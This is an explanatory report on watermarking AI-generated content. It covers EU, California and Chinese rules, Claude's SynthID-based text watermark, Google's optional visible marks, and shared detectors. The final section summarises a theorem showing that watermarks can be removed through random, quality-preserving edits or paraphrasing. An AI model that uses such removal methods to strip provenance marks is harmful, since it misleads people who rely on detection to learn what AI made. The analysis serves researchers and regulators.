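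Signatories must provide a free detector to everyone who might see the content. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if their detector is expensive to run. Because text watermarks are less reliable, a vendor may limit its text detector to verified experts with a legitimate need, including journalists, researchers and educational institutions. The restriction must end when more reliable methods become established. OpenAI's policy of considering applications case by case looks compatible with this, provided OpenAI gives these experts access.

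These terms make it much easier to test whether a vendor omits marks, because independent researchers can check as many passages as they like for free. Bontcheva and colleagues also require signatories to supply each result, on request, as a signed file with a timestamp and a hash of the content. A vendor then can't deny that its detector returned a negative result. It could still deny that its model wrote the passage, so the researcher would need separate evidence that it did, such as a recording of the session or a witness from the regulator.

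A vendor could make years of marked content unrecognisable as AI output by switching off its detector. The Code therefore lets signatories retire a detector only if its replacement works at least as well and can read the old marks. If a vendor stops offering its own detector without replacing it, for instance because it has gone out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities. They can then check old content when they need to, but the public loses access to the detector.

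Signatories to the Code test their own systems before release and regularly afterwards. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they may use internal ones, and bringing in outside experts is optional. They must measure accuracy on content of different lengths and subjects, which should reveal a watermark that barely works on short answers or mathematics. Authorities can ask vendors for compliance documentation and for access to the marking system and detector, but the Code doesn't require vendors to publish their test results.

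The tests are also a poor way to find output that a vendor left unmarked. To measure reliability, a signatory runs its detector on content that carries its mark and on content from elsewhere. A vendor that marked only half of what it sent to customers could still score very well, because the test would not include the unmarked half. To catch this, the regulator would have to compare the test system with the one customers use, or collect output from ordinary accounts itself.

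**Interoperable detection.** Someone with a suspicious image usually doesn't know which company's detector to try. By 2 February 2027, signatories must give their detectors a common means of access, put a public pointer to the right detector in the content, join a shared detection service, or do something equally useful. This makes it harder for a vendor to avoid scrutiny by keeping its detector obscure. It would also make a negative result more informative, since one search could rule out many vendors' marks.

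### Who signed

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the European Commission. They include many businesses that only use AI, which sign a separate section on labelling deep fakes and published text. In September the Commission listed 95 signatories to the section on marking, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney and xAI were not on the list. Adobe's absence is odd, since its Firefly generator already used Content Credentials in the 2025 audit. Amazon has signed all of the EU's separate code for general-purpose AI models, and xAI has signed one chapter, so neither company rejects all such codes. Of the ten companies in the audit that had their own image models, only OpenAI and Google are listed as signatories for marking.

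Companies that don't sign the Code of Practice still have to mark their output. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says they may have to compare their methods with the Code's and answer more requests for information. A company can't sign up for only some of the measures, but it can withdraw its signature with a letter from a senior executive. It then loses the easier route to showing compliance but keeps the same legal duty.

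### California and China

California and China have chosen rules that differ from Europe's. California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start to 2 August 2026, the same day as the European duty. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content have applied since September 2025.

| | EU | California | China |
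|---|---|---|---|
| **Content** | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| **Hidden mark** | Required | Required | Required in file metadata; watermarks encouraged |
| **Visible mark** | Optional for the vendor | Vendor must offer one; the user decides | Required for many services, unless the user asks for output without it |
| **Vendor's detector** | Required; text detectors may be limited to experts | Required, free and public | Not required |
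| **Penalty** | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $5,000 per violation, with each day a new violation | Depends on other laws |

California does not require vendors to mark AI-generated text, the medium in which OpenAI held its watermark back longest. The daily penalty also adds up slowly. A single continuing violation would cost about $1.8 million in a year, though a court could count several violations at once.

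California requires vendors that license out a model to include a contract term obliging the licensee to keep the system able to add the marks. If the vendor learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This rule addresses the gap that appeared in the audit, where marks disappeared between the model's maker and the app. But the 96 hours begin only when the vendor finds out, and a vendor that earns money from the licence has little reason to look. In Europe the business that runs the app has its own duty and faces its own fine, so enforcement doesn't depend on its supplier. From January 2027, California's amendment also bars sites that host AI systems from knowingly offering ones that don't add the required marks.

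In China, a vendor may provide output without the visible label if a user asks for it and the user agreement makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling. The vendor must keep a record of the transaction for at least six months, and the hidden metadata must stay in the file. The rules also forbid maliciously removing or forging labels, or supplying tools for doing so. Unlike the equivalent promise in Europe's voluntary Code, this ban applies to everyone.

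The record could help the authorities trace an unlabelled deep fake if they find it within six months and can tell which vendor to ask. The metadata would normally identify the vendor, but a user who wants to deceive people can delete it in seconds. China encourages watermarks, which would be harder to remove, but does not require them.

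## Anthropic's watermark on all Claude text

Anthropic signed the same Code of Practice as OpenAI, but it marks Claude's text everywhere, including in countries where no law requires it. The company announced this in an update to a support page, which Keverenge (2026) reported on 11 August in *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text*. Claude models released on or after 2 August would mark their text from the start, and Anthropic would add the watermark to older models during the law's transition period.

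### One watermark for every product

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark covers the Claude apps, the coding tool Claude Code, the API, and the Claude models that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer through their cloud services. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg points out that there is no visible label and that customers can't turn the watermark off.

Anthropic applies the watermark at the model level, so the text carries it whichever product the customer uses. This closes the gap found in the audit of image generators, because a company that builds an app on Claude sends its requests to Anthropic or a cloud partner and cannot skip the marking step.

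Anthropic says it marks text because of the EU's AI Act, and does so worldwide because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit the watermark by region. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, found this puzzling. The watermark only affects how the model picks words and needs no retraining, so Anthropic could presumably switch it on for European users alone. Someone replied to him that a vendor can't know where a text will end up, so the only reliable way to comply is to mark everything.

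The reply has some legal basis, because the European duty can apply to a vendor anywhere if people in the EU use the output. But two months later, under the same law, OpenAI turned its watermark on by default only for EU users, so some kind of regional limit was clearly possible. Perhaps "durable" means a limit that still works when customers travel or disguise their location. Anthropic hasn't explained the word and says it will keep evaluating other approaches, so it could still narrow the watermark to Europe.

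### How the tournament works

Claude's watermark is a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail. Like Aaronson's scheme, it uses a secret key to choose between likely words, but makes the choice through a knockout tournament.

The program combines the key with the last four tokens to produce a number called the seed, which it uses to give every word in the vocabulary a label of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. It then draws the entrants at random using the model's probabilities, so a likely word may enter several times. In each match the word with the higher label advances, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner of the final becomes the next word.

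Suppose the model has written "The weather today was cold and" and three words could come next. The last two columns show each word's chance of surviving the first round and of winning a two-round tournament.

| Word | Model's probability | Label in round 1 | Label in round 2 | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 0 | 1 | 25% | 32.5% |
| overcast | 30% | 1 | 1 | 45% | 58.5% |
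| windy | 20% | 1 | 0 | 30% | 9% |

Two rounds need four entrants. Suppose the draw pairs "grey" with "overcast" and "windy" with "grey". "Overcast" and "windy" win because each has a 1 in the first round and "grey" has a 0. In the final, "overcast" has a 1 and "windy" has a 0, so Claude writes "overcast".

The percentages come from a formula in *A Unified Framework for LLM Watermarks* (2026). If a word has probability *p* and label *g*, and *S* is the total probability of all the words with label 1, then one round changes the word's probability to

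$$q = p\,(1 + g - S)$$

For "overcast" in the first round, this is 0.3 × (1 + 1 − 0.5), or 45%.

This seed makes "overcast" more likely and "grey" less likely, but the opposite labels are equally likely after some other four tokens. If "grey" had a 1 in the first round and the other two had a 0, the probabilities after that round would be 75%, 15% and 10%. Averaging these with 25%, 45% and 30% gives the model's original probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The same cancellation works for any set of labels. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) restates the general theorem, which holds for any number of rounds if each match has two entrants.

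The cancellation fails when each match has three entrants. If the model gives one word 90% and another 10%, a single round of three-way matches would choose the first word only 88.2% of the time on average. Dathathri and colleagues offer three-way matches as an option for vendors who will accept some loss of quality for a stronger watermark.

The detector checks a text by using the key to recompute every word's labels and averaging them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text should score higher because words labeled 1 are more likely to be chosen. Checking takes little compute because the detector doesn't need to run the language model.

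### Short, factual and repetitive text

The tournament can only leave a signal where the model has a real choice. For the first round, the average label of the word that Claude writes works out at

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\left(1 - \sum p^2\right)$$

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all the candidate words. The three weather words give 0.655. If the model is 99% sure of one word and gives the rest to another, the figure is 0.505, which is barely different from chance. After "2 + 2 =", where every entrant in the tournament is "4", it is 0.5.

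If every word offered as much choice as the weather example, a one-round detector would need about 170 tokens to reach a z-score of 4, the threshold from Kirchenbauer's paper. If only one word in five offered that much choice, it would need about 4,200 tokens, or roughly 3,100 English words. A fifth of the signal requires 25 times the text because random variation shrinks only with the square root of the length. Google's experiments mostly used 30 rounds, which strengthens the signal, although each round adds less than the one before.

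Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than prose, though comments and arbitrary names leave some room for it. The company also says the watermark "isn't applied" where only one term is correct. This could describe a tournament in which all the candidates are the same word, or a separate cutoff, which no vendor had disclosed when Nemecek and colleagues looked.

Repetition also reduces the signal. If the same four tokens occur twice in an answer, they produce the same seed, and the repeated bias can trap the model in a loop. Dathathri and colleagues therefore skip the watermark whenever the preceding four tokens have already appeared in the answer. They also note that more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words. As Claude improves, its text may therefore become harder to recognise even if Anthropic doesn't change the watermark's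 settings.

### Does the watermark make Claude's writing worse?

In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026), the technology writer John Gruber argues that watermarking must make text less precise, because no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing and the method sometimes raises the odds of a less suitable word. He wants a model to choose the best word every time, for his purposes alone.

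Gruber is right about any single seed. In the example, "overcast" beats "grey" even though the model gave "grey" a higher probability. But an unmarked model doesn't always choose the most probable word either. It would write "overcast" or "windy" half the time, and a marked model with two entrants in each match does so just as often on average. His complaint is about choosing between words by chance, which language models usually do with or without a watermark.

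That defence depends on Anthropic using two entrants. Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work* notes that the company hasn't published its exact settings. Anthropic says that its watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which implies the two-entrant version, but customers have to take its word for it. The watermark also makes several answers to one question more alike than they would otherwise be, because the same four tokens always favour the same next words. The average conceals this effect, but Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety.

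Anthropic says that its internal tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability, but gives no figures. The published evidence comes from a live experiment by Google, which sent a random fraction of Gemini users' requests to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unwatermarked one, then compared the ratings on about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and its share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Neither difference was statistically significant.

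Gruber calls this evidence worthless, because nobody gives an answer a thumbs-down for saying "bananas" where "pineapple" would have been slightly better. He has a point about small differences in style, but the ratings do show that the watermark causes no gross failures, such as wrong answers or repeated sentences, at a rate users notice. Google also ran a more sensitive test, in which people compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found no significant difference in grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

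That study used Gemma 7B, a small model, to answer requests for simple explanations, so its results are little evidence of how a much better writer such as Claude would handle a short story. The mathematics is a stronger reason to expect no loss there, if Anthropic's settings are what the company implies.

Watermarking takes little extra computing, so that is a weak excuse for leaving the watermark out. In Google's test, a 30-round tournament increased the time per token by 0.57%. Anthropic also describes the effect on speed as negligible and says the watermark doesn't raise the price.

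### Older models and unusual settings

Anthropic now lists 19 models, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and says all of them watermark text in its own products. An early November version of the list omitted Opus 3 and showed only one of the three kinds of coverage for four other older models. Coverage therefore grew quickly around 2 December, the European deadline for systems already on the market.

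Text from six of the older models (Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, and Haiku 4.5) may not reliably carry the watermark if the customer changes temperature, top-k or top-p from its default. Temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most likely words. Top-k limits the choice to a fixed number of the most likely words, and top-p limits it to the most likely words that together make up a given share of the probability.

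Lowering the temperature makes the watermark harder to detect in any model. Going from 1 to 0.2 would raise the probability of "grey" in the weather example from 50% to about 92%, and a one-round detector would then need about 17 times as much text. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, so the key can't affect the choice. But SynthID-Text works at every temperature above zero, and Anthropic's caveat covers any change, including ones that give the model more choice. Anthropic doesn't explain why these six models have the problem.

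Under the caveat, customers who want unmarked text may be able to get it from Anthropic itself, but only by using an older model. The caveat also makes some omissions harder to prove. If a researcher finds no watermark in a company's text from Haiku 4.5, Anthropic can reply that the company may have changed the temperature. To get a clear answer, the researcher has to generate the text personally with the default settings.

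### Who can check Claude's text

In August, Anthropic told the press that it planned a free tool for users and third parties to check text for the watermark, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. The text detector is still in private preview. Regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can request access, which roughly matches the experts that the Code tells vendors to admit. Anthropic also admits "select enterprises" that need to check their own Claude output, where the early November version said only "enterprises". The company plans to widen access over time.

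Anyone can already check an image for Content Credentials on Anthropic's public page, *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but the page doesn't handle text. In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) observed in late November that most people still had no way to test a passage. A university may therefore be able to find a watermark in an essay that the student couldn't have checked before handing it in.

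Neither of Anthropic's public explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate. OpenAI published both for its own watermark. Until Anthropic does the same, researchers have no expected rates to compare their results with.

### Human writing that picks up the watermark

Many of the objections in August came from people who use Claude to improve their own writing. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* gives the example of a press officer who writes a release and has Claude tidy or translate it. Gruber concludes that Claude is no longer safe for anyone to use for proofreading. Anthropic replies that the watermark affects only the words Claude chooses, and that light corrections may involve too few words for the watermark to be detected.

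The arithmetic mostly supports Anthropic's position on proofreading. If Claude freely chooses 50 tokens of a 1,000-token essay and copies the rest, the expected z-score is only 0.5, using the one-round detector and the weather probabilities. If Claude chooses 400, the expected score rises to 3.9, close to the threshold. Fewer changes would be enough to trigger a system with more rounds, but correcting commas is still unlikely to get anyone accused.

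Translation is different, because Claude chooses every word. Anthropic confirms that Claude's translations carry the watermark, which closes the loophole left by the European exemption for translation. Someone who writes a paper in Spanish and has Claude translate it into English therefore gets a fully marked text. Anthropic says on its help page that a detected watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, but an editor who suspects the author may not read that page.

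Lilian Edwards, a specialist in internet law, mostly defends Anthropic in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (2026). She points out that the AI Act's exemption for editing help frees vendors from having to mark such text but doesn't forbid them to mark it. She blames false inferences on the people who draw them, and advises anyone whose reputation couldn't survive a Claude watermark to avoid using Claude even for part of a text. The software developer James Padolsey, whom Gruber quotes, thinks the burden falls on the wrong people, because honest users leave the watermark in while those who mean to deceive can rewrite the text until it's gone.

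Anthropic cannot reliably tell whether a paragraph that a customer pastes in is the customer's own work, so an exemption for human writing would be easy to abuse. But marking everything also burdens people who have done nothing wrong, and they have an understandable reason to prefer a vendor that doesn't mark everything.

### The cancellations of August 2026

Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026) summarises what Business Insider found on 14 August. Dozens of people had posted on X that they had cancelled because of the watermark. Business Insider interviewed four of them, some of whom provided confirmation. One, who worked in public policy, had cancelled a plan that starts at $100 a month and was moving to other companies' tools. He worried that using Claude to translate text or correct citations would leave a watermark that caused trouble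 in workplaces with strict rules about AI.

Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations since the announcement. Some users could still have cancelled because of the watermark. Suppose a service has a million subscribers and 5% cancel in an ordinary month, or about 1,700 a day. A hundred extra cancellations over four days would be too few to distinguish from normal variation. The company would almost certainly notice if 30% of subscribers left, which is the share of ChatGPT users who told OpenAI they would use a marked product less. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, it rules out an immediate loss on that scale, but not a slow loss of customers.

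The statement also came very early. On 14 August Anthropic was still describing the watermark as a feature of future models, so many of those who cancelled were probably reacting to the announcement before they had received any marked text. Outsiders also had no detector. A watermark that clients and employers can't read does little harm to someone who wants to hide their use of Claude, so the commercial cost could rise as Anthropic opens the detector to more people. This gives the company a reason to open it slowly.

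Later evidence is harder to interpret. In September, InternetUA's *Claude втрачає платних користувачів* (2026), a Ukrainian report on paying customers leaving Claude, listed the watermark alongside tight usage limits and new restrictions on other companies' agents, so even a clear rise in cancellations that month wouldn't show how many people left because of the watermark. Edwards notes that Google had introduced a very similar text watermark years earlier without a similar backlash, which suggests a low cost to Anthropic. But when Liu and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025, Google had marked text only in its Gemini apps, so developers who used its models in their own products had less to object to.

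Because Anthropic introduced the watermark everywhere, it has no unmarked customers for comparison. OpenAI could compare cancellations in the EU with those in other countries, where its text is unmarked, before and after its October release. If the monthly rate rose from 4% to 5% in the EU and from 4% to 4.2% elsewhere, the watermark would be a plausible cause of the 0.8-point difference, as long as nothing else changed only in Europe. The comparison would take OpenAI little effort, but only OpenAI has the data, and a company that would prefer a lighter marking duty has more reason to publish a high estimate of the loss than a low one.

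## Selling output without a visible mark

Google puts a small visible logo on images and video from its Gemini models, and for more than a year it reserved output without it mainly for its most expensive subscription. In August 2026 it let most other users turn the logo off too. Google's defence is that every file still carries signed metadata and the company's invisible watermark, SynthID. But a viewer has to suspect a picture before checking it for these hidden marks, whereas people can see a logo without suspecting anything.

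### The plan without the logo

Until May 2025, Google relied on SynthID alone to identify video from Veo, its video generator. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) then announced a visible mark "as an additional step to help people identify AI-generated content". The mark would appear on all Veo videos except those that subscribers to the Ultra plan created in Flow, a tool for filmmakers. Business Today (2025) reported that Ultra cost $249.99 a month and described the mark as subtle and easy to miss.

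Google later split its customers the same way for images. According to TechPlugged's *Google Adds AI-Image Detection to Gemini App Through SynthID Watermarking*, free and Pro users would keep getting a visible mark, while Ultra subscribers would get images without one for professional work.

Professionals have practical reasons to want clean images. *Regression*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, reports that when someone turns a marked image into video with Flow, the program treats the star-shaped logo as an object in the scene, so the star stays in the shot and moves or warps from frame to frame. This is a good reason to leave the logo off images that will go into a longer production. It doesn't explain why a Pro subscriber doing the same work had to keep the logo, or why the finished film shouldn't have one.

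OpenAI made a similar exception for video from Sora 2, which it released on 30 September 2025. 404 Media quotes OpenAI's policy that "at launch, all outputs carry a visible watermark". Eleven days after the release, Roboin Blog (2025) reported that the watermark had disappeared from videos that subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, a paid plan, generated from text prompts. OpenAI had not announced the change. The watermark also disappeared from videos that these subscribers had made earlier, so OpenAI had presumably kept unmarked copies or was adding the watermark only when someone viewed or downloaded a video.

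| Date | Product | Who could get output without a visible mark |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google Veo 3 video | Ultra subscribers, in Flow |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Sora 2 video | ChatGPT Pro subscribers, for videos made from text |
| November 2025 | Google Gemini images | Ultra subscribers |
| August 2026 | Google Gemini and Flow images, video and music | Most users, except in some countries |

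A fault in March 2026 showed how closely Google had tied the visible mark to billing. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that logos were appearing on Ultra subscribers' videos, although Google advertised the plan as free of them. A contributor to Google's support forum said an update had made the system treat Ultra accounts as cheaper ones and add the logo by default. The contributor also suggested that the EU's AI Act required visible marks for users in the EU and the UK. That is unlikely, because the Act's marking duty had not taken effect, allows hidden marks, and isn't UK law.

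### Why a vendor can charge for removing a logo

A visible logo shows viewers that a picture was made with AI and whose AI made it, so the vendor gets free advertising whenever a user publishes the picture. But a customer making an advertisement for another brand doesn't want Google's logo in the corner. The vendor can therefore offer the marked picture at a low price and charge more for the unmarked one, even though both cost the same to produce.

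A service might have 1,000 users, of whom 50 work in advertising or film and would pay $60 a month to remove the logo, while the other 950 would pay $2. If the vendor charges $2, everyone buys and it earns $2,000 a month. If it charges $60, only the professionals buy, but it earns $3,000. The other 950 users keep publishing output with the logo, which advertises the service. If that advertising is worth 50 cents a month per user, the vendor gains another $475. The higher price also leaves most users' output marked, so in this example the vendor's interest partly coincides with the public's.

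The price of Ultra doesn't measure how much its subscribers would pay to remove the logo, because the plan also gives them more credits for generating video and first access to experimental models.

A logo on most AI output makes the remaining output more convincing. In a feed of 100 clips, 30 might come from one generator, and 25 of those might have its logo. A viewer who knew these proportions would give a clip without a logo a 5 in 75 chance, or about 7%, of having come from the generator. If none of the clips had logos, the chance would be 30%. An exemption from the logo is most useful to a deceiver when few other people have one. A fee of $249.99 a month wouldn't stop a well-funded propaganda campaign, and someone with less money could crop out the logo.

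Easy removal also limits what a vendor can charge for unmarked output. According to Roboin Blog's *No external tools needed* (2026), people erased Gemini's star before August 2026 with outside websites or with Magic Eraser, a tool in Google's own photo app. A customer won't pay much more for unmarked output than avoiding this work is worth to them. Video takes more work because the logo has to be removed from every frame.

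Competition further lowers the price of removing the mark. Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) notes that ChatGPT and Midjourney no longer put visible marks on their images. Google's own AI Studio, a tool for developers, had also stopped adding them. A customer who can get an unmarked picture elsewhere has little reason to buy an expensive plan just to remove Gemini's star. Once rivals stop using logos, a vendor may lose less by giving up the income from removal than by losing customers.

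### What customers fear a label would cost them

David (2026) interviewed executives in and around India's advertising industry for *When AI content gets a label, does it lose its value?* Saket Dandotia, who founded Onetab.ai, expects companies to use AI openly for bulk work such as product descriptions. For work that builds a brand, he thinks an AI label could act as a "discount sticker", while proof of human authorship could become valuable because human effort is scarcer. Vishal Mehra, who runs the agency Popkorn, expects clients to argue that AI has reduced the work and to demand lower fees. Rahul Vengalil of Tgthr is more optimistic, and thinks transparency will help advertising and brands will compete on creativity whatever tools they use.

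These are predictions from people with a commercial interest in the answer, and none of them gives a measurement. Someone could test the "discount sticker" by showing the same advertisement to two randomly chosen groups, with a logo for only one of them, and comparing what each group would pay for the product. The test should treat different kinds of work separately, since Dandotia expects a discount for brand advertising but not necessarily for product descriptions.

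Removing the logo wouldn't prevent all the losses these executives describe. A client negotiating an agency's fee can still ask whether the agency used AI, or run a detector. Kartik Mehta of Channel Factory, another of David's interviewees, expects platforms to show mass-produced AI content to fewer people, and a platform can look for hidden marks automatically. Removing the logo mostly keeps ordinary viewers from learning that an advertisement was made with AI, because they see it for a few seconds and are unlikely to investigate.

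An advertiser loses much less from a hidden mark than from a visible one, because fewer viewers will notice it. If learning that AI made an advertisement lowers its value to a viewer by 10%, and half of viewers notice a visible logo, the average loss is 5%. If only one viewer in 1,000 checks for a hidden mark, the average loss is 0.01%. Claude's users had more to fear from a hidden watermark than advertisers do, because an employer or teacher has a much stronger reason to run a detector than someone looking at an advertisement.

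### The August 2026 setting

In July 2026, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of Gemini, asked users for their biggest complaints. Thousands replied, and removing the visible mark was among their ten most popular requests. Enough users minded the mark for Google to act within weeks, but the share of all users who minded it can't be inferred from the replies because the respondents were self-selected.

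Google announced the new setting, called Media Watermark, on 14 August. Android Authority's *Google now lets you remove the watermark from Gemini's creations* (2026) explains that the visible mark remains if the user leaves the setting on. Search Engine Journal's *Google Lets You Turn Off Visible Watermarks In Gemini* adds that the choice applies to everything the user creates from then on. A user who turns the mark off for one private joke will therefore also get unmarked pictures later, including any that could mislead people, unless they turn it back on.

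Neither of these sources mentions a restriction to paid plans, and Roboin Blog describes the setting as a free way to remove the star. Flow requires a subscription to AI Plus, Pro or Ultra, or a qualifying account on Workspace, Google's package for organisations. Thairath Online's *Google Allows Users to Toggle AI Watermarks on Images, Videos, and Music* (2026) reports that work and school accounts don't get the setting. For personal accounts in most countries, Google has apparently stopped reserving output without a visible mark for Ultra subscribers.

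Woodward said the setting would not appear in countries where the law requires visible marks. TechRadar's *Gemini now lets you turn off the visible watermark* (2026) gives China as an example. Google's help documentation for Flow says Flow adds the mark automatically for people who live in India, South Korea or Vietnam.

Other reports describe a paid exception in those three countries. David writes that Google's help documentation limits the setting in India to Ultra subscribers, and Thairath Online reports the same limit for South Korea and Vietnam as well. Google may have had different rules for Gemini and Flow, or changed its rules during the rollout. If the reports are correct, Google was selling an exemption from a mark that it said the law required. The law may allow exceptions, as China's does for users who accept responsibility for labelling, but an exception that depends on the price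 of a subscription would need further explanation.

### Who can read the hidden marks

Woodward described the change as a balance between creative control and safety, and said people could still ask Gemini or Google Search whether AI had made an image. He is right that the files can still be checked. SynthID adds a signal to an image's pixels, and Google says it usually survives resizing, recolouring and compression. A very simple picture may have too little detail to hold the signal, just as a sentence with only one possible next word can't hold a text watermark. The signed metadata is easier to lose than the pixel signal.

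Google first let ordinary users check images for SynthID in Gemini on 20 November 2025 (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). It later extended the checks to video and audio, and then to Search and Chrome. Google also restricted a separate website, the SynthID Detector, to selected testers for more than a year. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, reports that Google opened the site to everyone on 7 October 2026, almost eight weeks after it announced the setting that removes the logo. Visitors must log in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account, and a Google representative confirmed to Simons that there was no other way to get access.

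Gemini's checker also requires an account. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* limits users to about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files in any 24 hours, and each video must be shorter than 90 seconds. Ten images a day is enough for a curious viewer but too few for an auditor. If Google left 1% of its images unmarked at random, an auditor would have to test about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take a month with a single account.

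People appear to check only a tiny fraction of marked content. Google had marked more than 20 billion items by November 2025, according to Kohli and Richardson. When Google announced the extension to Search and Chrome in 2026, SecurityBrief put the total at more than 100 billion images and videos and reported 50 million checks in Gemini. That is roughly one check for every 1,600 of the about 80 billion newly marked items.

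This ratio makes hidden marks look less useful than they are. Many of the images probably never left their creator's account, and a journalist who checks one widely shared fake can inform millions of people. On the other hand, some of the checks must have been of real photographs or other companies' images. In any case, the system works best for content important enough for someone to investigate. It does little for a person who sees a fake photograph in a family group chat and has no reason to doubt it. Google's subtle logo at least gave that person a chance to notice, though it might not have helped much either.

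A viewer who does check can still draw the wrong conclusion. Google tells users that if Gemini finds no SynthID watermark, the image or video "wasn't created or edited by Google AI", but acknowledges that repeated alterations can make the watermark undetectable. The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, tested a photograph of a screen showing a Google-generated image and reports that the detector missed the watermark (EBU, 2026). A viewer who followed Google's advice would have wrongly concluded that Google AI hadn't created or edited the image. OpenAI handles this better by drawing no conclusion when its verifier returns a negative result.

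When OpenAI removed the logo from paying customers' Sora videos, viewers had less to check. OpenAI said in its launch policy that Sora videos also contained signed metadata, and that it could trace them back to Sora with internal search tools. Outsiders couldn't use those tools, so if a platform also stripped the metadata, only OpenAI could still trace the video this way. OpenAI's public verifier still didn't accept video when the EBU examined it in summer 2026, so journalists were uploading screenshots from suspicious videos instead, hoping a single frame would reveal something about the whole clip.

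The day before Woodward's announcement, Google released Credentio, an open-source library that verifies Content Credentials without sending the file to Google. SynthID detection, however, is a service that Google runs, and Google decides who gets automated access. InfoQ's *Google Expands SynthID Adoption for AI Watermarking, Previews Content Detection API* (2026) reports that Google first offered automated access to chosen partners, including Shutterstock, Snap and Canva. This put small newsrooms and researchers who wanted to scan thousands of images at a disadvantage.

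### A watermark shared by competitors

On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding SynthID watermarks to images from ChatGPT, Codex and its API. It had been attaching Content Credentials to its images since 2024, and SynthID served as a backup if that metadata was lost. OpenAI needed the watermark more than Google did, because OpenAI adds a visible mark to an image only if the user asks for one. In July it extended the watermark to audio.

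Google and OpenAI both used the SynthID watermark, but at first Gemini recognised it only in Google's content, and OpenAI's verifier recognised it only in OpenAI's. Someone with a picture of unknown origin had to try both, and might also have needed the separate detectors from Meta, which uses its own watermark, and from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

The website that Google opened in October can detect SynthID in files from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says that Apple will join them soon. A viewer can now rule out several companies with one upload. The European Code of Practice requires this kind of shared access from February 2027.

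Google, a competitor, now runs a detector for OpenAI's watermark. A researcher can generate 100 images on an ordinary ChatGPT account and test the unaltered files on both companies' sites. If neither site finds a watermark in 20 of them, OpenAI probably failed to mark those images. If Google's site finds a watermark that OpenAI's misses, OpenAI's detector is more likely at fault. OpenAI therefore can't conceal an omission just by restricting its own verifier. Google might welcome seeing a rival caught, but it also wants other companies to keep using SynthID and may prefer to deal with their failures quietly.

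Google's own images don't get the same independent check. OpenAI's verifier only looks for signals from OpenAI's tools, so anyone looking for SynthID in a Google image depends on Google's detectors. If Google left the watermark off some images, or set its detection threshold too high, a researcher could see known Gemini images test negative but would have no second detector to help identify the cause.

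The shared site also gives Google some control over how people check its partners' content, because Google decides who can log in, how many files they can test and how to explain the results. Google could be holding the partners' watermark keys itself or passing each file to the partner for checking. If it holds keys that can also create the watermark, it could in principle put OpenAI's mark on an image that OpenAI never made, and OpenAI's own verifier would accept the forged mark as genuine.

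## How well watermarks withstand deliberate removal

Google's case for making its logo optional depends on the invisible watermark staying in the file. In tests from 2025 and 2026, the better image watermarks survived compression and light cropping, but none withstood every deliberate attack. Text watermarks did worse, because one rewrite by another language model usually removed them. A vendor can remove its own watermark without using any of these attacks.

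### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power can't remove it without making the content noticeably worse. The attacker in the theorem has a marked answer and its prompt, but doesn't have the key or even know which watermark the vendor uses.

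The theorem assumes that this attacker can judge whether another answer to the same prompt is as good as the original. It also assumes that the attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to any other.

An attacker has to preserve the text's quality but can change its meaning. A student who wants an essay on the French Revolution, for example, can accept different points if the essay would earn the same grade. After enough random changes, the text no longer depends on the vendor's key, so the detector flags it no more often than unmarked text.

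If the detector's false positive rate is *f*, the basic theorem gives the attacker a success rate of about (1 − *f*)/2. The factor of one half appears because the theorem's assumptions cover only answers of at least median quality. Extending them to weaker answers brings the success rate close to 1 − *f*, or 99% when *f* is 1%.

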